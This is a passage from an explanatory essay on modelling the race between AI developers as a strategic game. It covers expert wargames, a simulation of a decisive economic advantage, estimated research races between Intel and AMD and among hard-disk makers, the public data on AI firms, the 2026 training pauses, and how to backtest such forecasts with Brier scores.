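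A language model can also give a valid answer without understanding the race. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state correctly only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. When they presented the same rules and payoffs in eight stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story. More capable models may understand the race much better, but that needs testing before anyone treats their choices as strategy.

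So language models are poor stand-ins for people in this game. People recruited online may also be poor stand-ins for AI companies, because someone playing for £2 has no shareholders, government or staff to answer to and can't spend months studying a rival.

### Experts playing governments and companies

The role-play that Avin and colleagues described in 2020 grew into Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In 39 of the games, at least some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

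Each turn represents two years. As in the 2020 version, teams divide their research capacity among projects on a technology tree and can keep their work secret. Each team also chooses up to two policy actions, which it can describe in its own words. All teams commit to their choices at the same time, and a facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

The technology tree has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both lead through several levels towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also research safety. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe.

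Some recurring storylines also appear in the solved models. Companies compete for researchers and computing power. They urge governments to take safety seriously but often neglect it themselves until the end. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly are rare, and when teams reach one, somebody usually breaks it.

Other storylines depend on actions that most of the solved models leave out. Governments and companies steal each other's research, and a successful theft on the last turn can change who is ahead. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. A follower in a patent-race model can only keep investing or quit, though Root's model does allow pre-emptive strikes. China also invaded Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, mainly because of the chips made there. These invasions slowed American AI research but didn't stop it.

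In the 43 games, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost all of them. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader may wait for years because it expects to profit safely afterwards. A team in the last turn of a game has no later profits to wait for. This may explain part of the difference, and it makes the result weaker evidence about companies that expect to stay in business.

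The storylines come from the facilitators' memories. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking 11 themes, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the 2024 study, the three facilitators reread their own forms and separately listed the patterns they had noticed. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators sorted their notes into 12 groups and named each group.

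Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words such as "often" and "usually" to describe how common a storyline was. Without records of every game, a reader can't tell whether "often" means 15 games or 35, and a dramatic attack is easier to remember than an uneventful turn. The three facilitators' accounts also aren't independent, because they designed the game together, decided the results of players' actions, exchanged lessons between games and wrote the paper.

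The rules also encourage some of the storylines, because the designers deliberately made companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. When the facilitators report that governments were slow to react, they are partly describing their own design. But the games are useful for finding moves that a game tree is missing. If experienced players keep stealing research or attacking the leader, a modeller should have a good reason to leave those actions out.

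### Two blocs that follow fixed rules

In Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026), equations rather than players' choices determine how two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, change. Sytsma examines whether an early lead in AGI fades or keeps growing until the follower can no longer catch up. Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage.

The simulation tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, deployment, and the hardware to run the AI. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which provides experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. But each gap also tends to shrink, because the follower learns from the leader and markets for the leader's AI become saturated.

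If hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the first two gaps determine what happens. Once the leader's initial advantages have ended, the equations are

yearly change in technology gap = λ₁ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ₂ × deployment gap

Here β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ how much better technology increases deployment. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the imitation model.) If λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, each gap would shrink if left alone. The lead still grows if

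βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose λ₁ is −0.14, which by itself would halve the technology gap in about five years, and λ₂ is −0.10, so their product is 0.014. If β and ρ are both 0.10, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.014, and the lead eventually disappears. If both are 0.15, their product is 0.0225, which is more than 0.014, and the lead grows.

With both gaps at 0.4, the technology gap in the first case shrinks by 0.016 a year and the deployment gap stays the same. In the second case, the technology gap grows by 0.004 a year and the deployment gap by 0.02. These differences are small at first but add up, and the follower in the second case falls further behind even though it keeps learning from the leader.

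If λ₁ is positive, better AI directly speeds up AI research, and the technology gap can grow even if deployment contributes nothing. This is the "intelligence explosion" version of a decisive advantage. Sytsma mainly argues that an economic advantage can become decisive without an intelligence explosion.

A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower. It limits how far the leader can deploy its AI, but the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. With fast investment, its lead then grows if

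βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

where μ measures how strongly a lead in income increases the hardware gap, and λ₃ how quickly that gap would otherwise shrink. Suppose β is 0.10, λ₁ is −0.14 and λ₃ is −0.10. If μ is 0.03, the left side is 0.003 and the right side 0.0098, so the lead fades. If μ is 0.06, the left side is 0.006 and the right side 0.0056, so the lead grows. A follower could therefore be safe from a rival that reinvests little and lose permanently to one that reinvests twice as much.

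Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma runs the simulation with thousands of combinations. Some lead to convergence and others to extreme dominance. Sytsma also tests interventions by the follower and finds that acting while the gap is small works much better than a greater effort later. An intelligence explosion is especially hard to counter once it has begun.

Fixed rules are useful mainly because they give one path for each set of parameters and starting values. The modeller doesn't have to find equilibria or choose between them, and can include economic feedback that would make a game tree enormous. The modeller can also easily use the conditions above to identify which feedback makes a lead grow.

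But the equations only describe how the blocs react to the present gap between them. In a game-tree model, a follower that saw its position would soon be hopeless could compare continuation values to choose whether to invest heavily now, negotiate, sabotage its rival or give up. In the simulation, it carries on as before unless the modeller adds an intervention. The leader doesn't anticipate the follower's response either, so it never speeds up to discourage a challenge or slows down to avoid provoking an attack.

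The simulation's fixed rates of catching up also affect its results. Sytsma notes that if the follower's efforts to catch up grew stronger as the gap widened, the lead could settle at a very large but stable size instead of growing forever. The simulation also assumes that AGI works reliably and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Slowing down therefore brings no safety benefit in the model, so a government can't use it to decide whether to slow down for safety.

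## Can such a model be fitted to data and tested as a forecast?

Unlike Sytsma, economists studying some older industries have had enough records to estimate the parameters of a research race. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* traces the first work of this kind to the early 2000s. Two of the races economists have estimated since then were in computer hardware.

### Intel and AMD

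In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) fitted a model to Intel and AMD, which together sold 95 per cent of the processors in personal computers. Their data cover the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004 and include prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and processor speeds. They also used surveys of the computers people already owned, because processors don't wear out and each new one competes with those already in use.

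The model builds on Ericson and Pakes's model. Every quarter, each company sets a price and a research budget. Its research either raises the speed of its best processor by 20 per cent or fails. Success is more likely if the company spends more, and also if it is behind, because it can learn from the leader.

The researchers estimated seven parameters, such as how much buyers will pay for speed and how productive each company's research is. For each set of values it tried, a program solved for an equilibrium, simulated the 48 quarters many times, and compared 15 statistics from the simulations with the real ones. It searched for the values that brought the simulated statistics closest to the real ones.

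| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average Intel price | $220 | $206 |
| Average AMD price | $100 | $123 |
| Intel's progress, in steps per quarter | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| AMD's progress, in steps per quarter | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Intel's research spending as a share of revenue | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| AMD's research spending as a share of revenue | 20.3% | 22.3% |
| Quarters in which Intel was ahead or level | 83% | 93% |

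Seven parameters reproduce most of these figures fairly well. But a statistical test rejects the model, which Goettler and Gordon say is typical because the real world is too complicated for a workable model to copy exactly. A forecaster would worry most about the bottom row, where the model puts AMD ahead in only three or four of the 48 quarters, when it was actually ahead in eight. Because the program fitted the parameters to these figures, the match doesn't show that the model could have predicted them.

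Goettler and Gordon then removed AMD from the model and solved it again. Intel's prices rose by about half, and buyers lost $12 billion a year. But processors improved 4.2 per cent faster, because a monopolist that can charge high prices gains more from persuading people to replace their old computers.

This can't be confirmed directly from the data, because AMD was present in every quarter. The result also depends on how the companies set prices. If they ignore the effect of current sales on later demand, processors improve slightly faster with AMD than without it.

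### The switch to smaller hard disks

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) studied a race to adopt a new technology. Makers of hard disks moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disks in the 1980s and 1990s, and established companies were slower to switch than newcomers. Igami found that at least 57 per cent of this gap arose because the new disks would take sales from the established companies' old ones.

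An earlier draft, Igami (2013), put the share at 51 per cent and described the method in detail. Igami first estimated how buyers chose between the two sizes and what each cost to make. These estimates gave each company's yearly profit for any number of rivals. Igami then found the costs of switching and entering that best explained when companies switched, entered or quit.

In the draft's estimates, it cost an established company less than half as much to switch as it cost a newcomer to enter, so high costs don't explain the delay. The model gets the broad history right but misses some of the detail. The number of companies making only the new disks peaks at about ten in both the model and the data, but the model leaves about ten companies in 1998, when there were actually seven.

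Some states had several equilibria. Igami's program started all companies from the same strategy, let them respond to one another, and used the first equilibrium it reached. In the draft, Igami calls this a practical necessity. The estimated costs therefore depend partly on a selection rule that was not tested against the data.

The draft also shows how companies' strategic choices can reverse a trend. In the model, the share of established companies that switch to the new disks each year rises to 37 per cent in 1988 and then drops to 1 per cent. Companies hurry to switch before their rivals do, but once about a dozen are making the new disks, too little profit is left for another. Extrapolating the rise up to 1988 would have missed the drop.

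Igami and Uetake (2016) estimated another model for 1996 to 2015, when mergers and exits reduced a dozen disk makers to three. In their model, companies move one at a time in a random order. They conclude that authorities should block mergers once five or fewer companies are left.

### Working back from choices to payoffs

Igami's last step treats a choice as evidence of what a company expected to gain from it. Researchers can't see every reason for a decision, so they usually add a random private cost to each option. In the most common version, a company that expects to gain d more from expanding than from holding expands with probability

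1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If an AI developer expands in 73 per cent of the quarters in which it is level with its rival, d is 1 relative to the size of the random costs. But d combines everything the developer cares about, including the gain from a better chance of winning and the expected loss from a disaster. A gain of 3 and a loss of 2 fit this record as well as a gain of 5 and a loss of 4, because both give a d of 1.

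| Chance that the developer expands | Gain 3, loss 2 | Gain 5, loss 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 73% | 73% |
| After a tax of 0.5 on expanding | 62% | 62% |
| If the risk of disaster halves | 88% | 95% |
| If the prize halves | 38% | 18% |

The forecaster can predict the effect of the tax without knowing which column is right, because the tax changes d by the same amount in both. To predict the effect of a smaller prize, the forecaster has to know how large the prize was. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) treats the question of which predictions the data support separately from the question of which parameters they reveal. (The table holds the rival's behaviour fixed. In a full model the rival would respond too, which can make even the tax hard to predict.)

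Goettler and Gordon's estimates are a real example of this difficulty. AMD's market share never rose above 22 per cent, even while it had the faster processor. Their model can explain this only if buyers would pay $194 more for the Intel brand. But antitrust lawsuits accused Intel of rewarding computer makers that used only its processors. If those rewards kept AMD out of shops, some of what looks like brand loyalty may have been lack of choice. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what would happen if the rewards stopped.

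Different equilibria can also produce similar data. Suppose a researcher observes 100 races with the payoffs of the chicken game in the first section. In half of them Developer 1 expands and Developer 2 gives way, and in the other half the roles are reversed. Each developer expands half the time, exactly as in the mixed equilibrium. The researcher can tell the two cases apart only by counting the races in which both expand, which would be none in the first case and about 25 in the second. The researcher can't make this comparison with only one race.

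Researchers with enough data can estimate the game without solving it. They first measure how often companies make each choice in each state, then find the payoffs that would make those choices sensible. This two-step method works even if the model has several equilibria, provided that all the data come from the same one. But it needs many observations of each state. Goettler and Gordon had too few, so they assumed that their model has only one equilibrium. Igami couldn't use the method either, because the data came from a single worldwide market that kept changing.

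Habitual spending can also look like strategy. If the leading AI developer spends more than its rivals year after year, being ahead may make further spending more worthwhile, or its managers may be inclined to spend heavily in any position. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, explain why the difference matters for policy. In the first case, a temporary intervention such as a six-month pause could have lasting effects, because it could change who leads. In the second, spending would return to its old level afterwards.

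In an application to household cola purchases, Chen and colleagues found that ignoring lasting differences between households understated the response to prices by up to about 85 per cent. They could separate households into types because they observed many households over time, whereas nobody can observe many separate races to AGI.

Blevins also notes that researchers usually assume companies make decisions as often as the data arrive, and shows that this can bias the estimated costs. Suppose a developer's quarterly accounts show that it changes its research budget in one quarter out of ten, but not how often it reviews that budget. If it reviews the budget every quarter, it changes it at 10 per cent of reviews, which implies that changing is worth 2.2 less than carrying on. If it reviews the budget every other quarter, it changes it at 20 per cent of reviews, and the figure is 1.4.

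### What outsiders can see of the AI race

As of October 2026, ChatGPT has been out for less than four years, about a third of the period that Goettler and Gordon's data on Intel and AMD cover. Still, some public evidence exists for several inputs to a race model.

| Input | Where outsiders can see it | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Quarterly accounts of listed companies | How much of it goes to frontier research |
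| Revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a year) | Company statements and press reports | How much of it depends on having the best model |
| Who is ahead, and how often the lead changes | Benchmark scores at each release | Models that a developer hasn't released |
| How fast followers catch up | The delay before open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the best closed ones | How much the followers copied and how much they discovered |

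Goettler and Gordon had similar problems even though their data were much better. Their figures for research spending covered each whole company, so they assumed that Intel and AMD divided this spending among their businesses in proportion to revenue. This was reasonable for Intel, which earned 87 per cent of its revenue from microprocessors in 2003, but it would be much less so for a company that builds data centres both for its own AI research and to rent to customers.

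They also had to join two speed tests, because neither covered the whole period. AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a modeller would have to join many more, and each join could shift the estimated gap between developers. Even so, benchmarks show who was publicly ahead and when, which Koubi's Cold War spending totals could not.

The delay before open-weight models catch up could help to estimate how much followers learn from leaders. Goettler and Gordon estimated this mainly from the average gap between Intel and AMD, because a company that learns easily from its rival never falls far behind. In a version of their model with two equally matched companies and no such learning, a company that fell seven steps behind gave up. How much followers learn matters just as much for AI, but a short delay could also mean that followers are good at research or that leaders are holding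 back their best models.

The payoff from winning is much harder to estimate. Intel and AMD earned part of their payoff every quarter, so their sales showed what a lead was worth. Nobody has sold AGI, so a modeller would need another measure, such as investors' valuations. Igami considered using valuations for the disk makers that survived to 1998, but dropped the idea for three reasons given in the draft: the survivors were not typical, some belonged to conglomerates, and private companies had no share price. A modeller of AI developers would face the same problems, and would also have to work out how much of each valuation depends on AGI.

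Developers' beliefs about disaster are hidden too, and we can learn little about the true risk from the record so far. In the earlier numerical example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cutoffs between racing and pacing are hazards of 5 and 10 per cent a year. Suppose real developers had spent four years above the safety threshold. Their chance of avoiding disaster would have been 82 per cent at a hazard of 5 per cent, and 67 per cent at a hazard of 10 per cent. A forecaster who began by thinking the two hazards equally likely would, after four years without disaster, give the lower one a 55 per cent chance.

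Developers' statements about the risk are also an unreliable measure of what they believe. A company may exaggerate the danger to win regulation that burdens its rivals, or play it down to reassure customers. Asking employees anonymously might help, but the people who set budgets are few and easy to identify.

Developers' private progress is the last large gap in the data. A modeller who uses release dates to measure capability may mistake a delayed release for slow research. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could fill part of this gap if they published dated results.

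### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Not every AI leader agreed, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already leading.

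Some race models do not allow such a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops can never restart. In the three-step race, both available speeds move a developer forward. A modeller who leaves pauses out to keep the mathematics simple has not predicted that they won't happen, so a pause in 2026 doesn't test these models.

Other models allow pauses. A state in Stafford and colleagues' race can wait in any period, and the companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can stop and start freely. In the second model, though, two companies that start level on the safety threshold always race when the hazard is low and they discount the future heavily, so a real pause would count against that version of the model. But speed in the model covers all of a company's progress, so a company that suspends one training run while its researchers carry on with other work may barely slow down.

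A pause can also have causes that no race model describes. A company that stops so its engineers can fix a misbehaving system might have stopped even if it had no rivals. To learn about the race, a forecaster has to look at whether the rivals then sped up to take advantage, carried on as before, or slowed down too.

Even when a leader slows down for strategic reasons, observers can learn little from this at first. Fudenberg and Koh compare two cases in which a leader keeps to the pace of safety while its rival catches up. In one, the rival then paces as well. In the other, the rival goes on racing, so the leader would have done better to race from the start. The two cases look identical until the rival catches up. In the second case, slowing down is worth only 1.5 per cent less to the leader than racing, so a little public goodwill, or a small mistake about the rival's plans, could lead it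 to slow down anyway.

A developer's public support for pacing is even weaker evidence. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt of the first section, even a developer that intends to race earns more if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to advocate restraint. Cutting a budget or letting inspectors in is stronger evidence, because a developer that planned to race would lose by doing so.

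In the coming years, forecasters could watch which slowdown agreements the leading companies support. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would prefer everyone to slow down together, with the gap unchanged. If leaders support only agreements that preserve their lead, their behavior would fit the critics' account better than the model.

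Suppose a forecaster thinks racing and pacing are equally likely to describe the industry, and puts the chance of at least one large pause in a year at 20 per cent under racing and 60 per cent under pacing. One pause then raises the chance of pacing from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second, independent pause raises it to 90 per cent. But if both companies paused because the same incident alarmed them, the second pause adds almost no evidence. If the forecaster attributes the first pause to an engineering fault that was equally likely under either model, the chance of pacing stays at 50 per cent. The events of 2026 are too few, too connected and too open to interpretation for a forecaster to choose between the models.

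### How to run a proper test

In a backtest, a modeller makes forecasts using only what people knew at some earlier date, then compares them with what happened. Goettler and Gordon's data would allow a good backtest. AMD's processors caught up with Intel's in mid-2000, so a modeller could estimate the parameters from data up to the end of 1999 and calculate the model's probability that AMD would catch up within a year.

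For AI, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date and freeze the model, including its payoffs, its data and the weight on each equilibrium.
2. Write questions about spending, the gap between developers and pauses, each with a deadline and a named source that will settle it.
3. Publish a probability for every question.
4. Publish probabilities from a simple rival method for the same questions. This could extrapolate the trend for spending and gaps and use the past frequency of pauses.
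5. Score both sets after the deadline.

Freezing the weights matters because a modeller can fit a model with several equilibria to almost any outcome once it is known. In the three-step race, a modeller who waits for the result can always find an equilibrium in which the actual winner wins.

The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The forecasts below are invented to show how it works.

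| Question for the coming year | Trend | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the leading developers raise capital spending by at least 40 per cent? | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| Will the gap between first and second place shrink? | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| Will a leading developer stop its largest training run for a month? | 10% | 30% | No |

The trend scores 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.09. The game scores 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, an average of 0.073. The game has the better (lower) average, even though the trend was closer on two of the three questions.

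Three questions are too few to show which forecast is better, though. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70 per cent of the time, and that the game always gives them a probability of 70 per cent while the trend gives them 50. The game's probability is correct, but luck affects the scores so much that its average lead would be twice the standard error only after about 84 independent questions. Questions about one race are far from independent, because a single breakthrough or accident could settle many of them at once. Asking about many companies and shorter periods would help a little.

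A backtest also can't exclude what the modeller already knows. Someone who builds a model in late 2026 and freezes it at the end of 2024 may leave out every fact from 2025 and still include an option to pause because developers have since used one. Publishing forecasts now and waiting avoids this problem but takes a year or two.

The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted in 2020 ranked validating forecasts, including those that can only be partly checked so far, among the highest priorities for research on AI progress. A race model could be better suited to such validation than most scenarios, because it predicts next year's spending as well as how the race ends.

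### Combining the game with a trend

Trend extrapolation can be hard to beat as a forecasting method. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an exception among attempts to forecast AI. They suggest that other forecasts may have done badly because their targets, such as general machine intelligence, were much less specific than a chess rating.

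A trend-based timeline works in the same way. The forecaster measures something such as computing power or the length of task that AI can complete, extends the line, and reads off the date at which it crosses some level. The method doesn't take account of what any developer wants. It works well as long as the causes of past progress continue, but it can't predict a change in rivals' behaviour.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, drew on trend extrapolation for the pace of progress and on wargames for how companies and governments might react. Like Intelligence Rising, these wargames can suggest moves that a solved game would leave out, but they don't test whether a move serves the player's interest.

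In Goettler and Gordon's model, the fastest processor improves by about 55 per cent a year when Intel faces AMD, and by about 58 per cent when Intel is alone. Removing AMD hardly changes the pace, although it raises prices by half. This suggests that, if AI is similar, a forecaster should estimate the pace of progress from the trend and use the game to estimate how developers' behaviour would change it.

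Suppose an extrapolation puts some milestone four years away. A forecaster then solves a race model and finds three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, developers go on competing as they do now. In the second, they compete harder and progress is 20 per cent faster. In the third, they hold back and progress is half as fast as it is now.

| Equilibrium | Weight | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
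| Competition as now | 60% | 4 |
| More intense competition | 20% | 3.3 |
| Pacing | 20% | 8 |

Four years is still the most likely wait, but the average is about 4.7 years, and there is a one in five chance that the milestone is eight years away. The forecaster sets the weights by judgement, because a cluster's share of simulated runs is not a probability. Uncertainty in the trend would widen the spread further.

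Past progress came from developers that were already racing, so the trend includes the effect of their rivalry. Speeding up the trend because "developers are racing" would count that effect twice. The game should change the forecast only where it gives a reason for competition to become stronger or weaker than it was while the trend was forming.

Sometimes the trend itself depends on what developers expect their rivals to do. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing along a smooth curve. The curve predicted progress so well that the semiconductor industry's trade association adopted it in its technology roadmap. Companies could then plan to keep up with the curve because they expected their rivals to, which would have helped sustain it. A trend that depends on such expectations could last for decades, but it could also end quickly if developers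 began to think their rivals were slowing down.

The game is most useful for forecasting the effect of an untried policy. Igami's draft simulates a broad patent on the smaller disks and finds that the effect depends on whether companies expect it, which extending the trend in disk sales would not have revealed. If companies know about the patent in advance, fewer of them pay to enter, and total welfare between 1981 and 1998 is 0.5 per cent higher than without it. If the patent comes as a surprise in 1988, companies have already spent most of the money, and welfare is 48 per cent lower.
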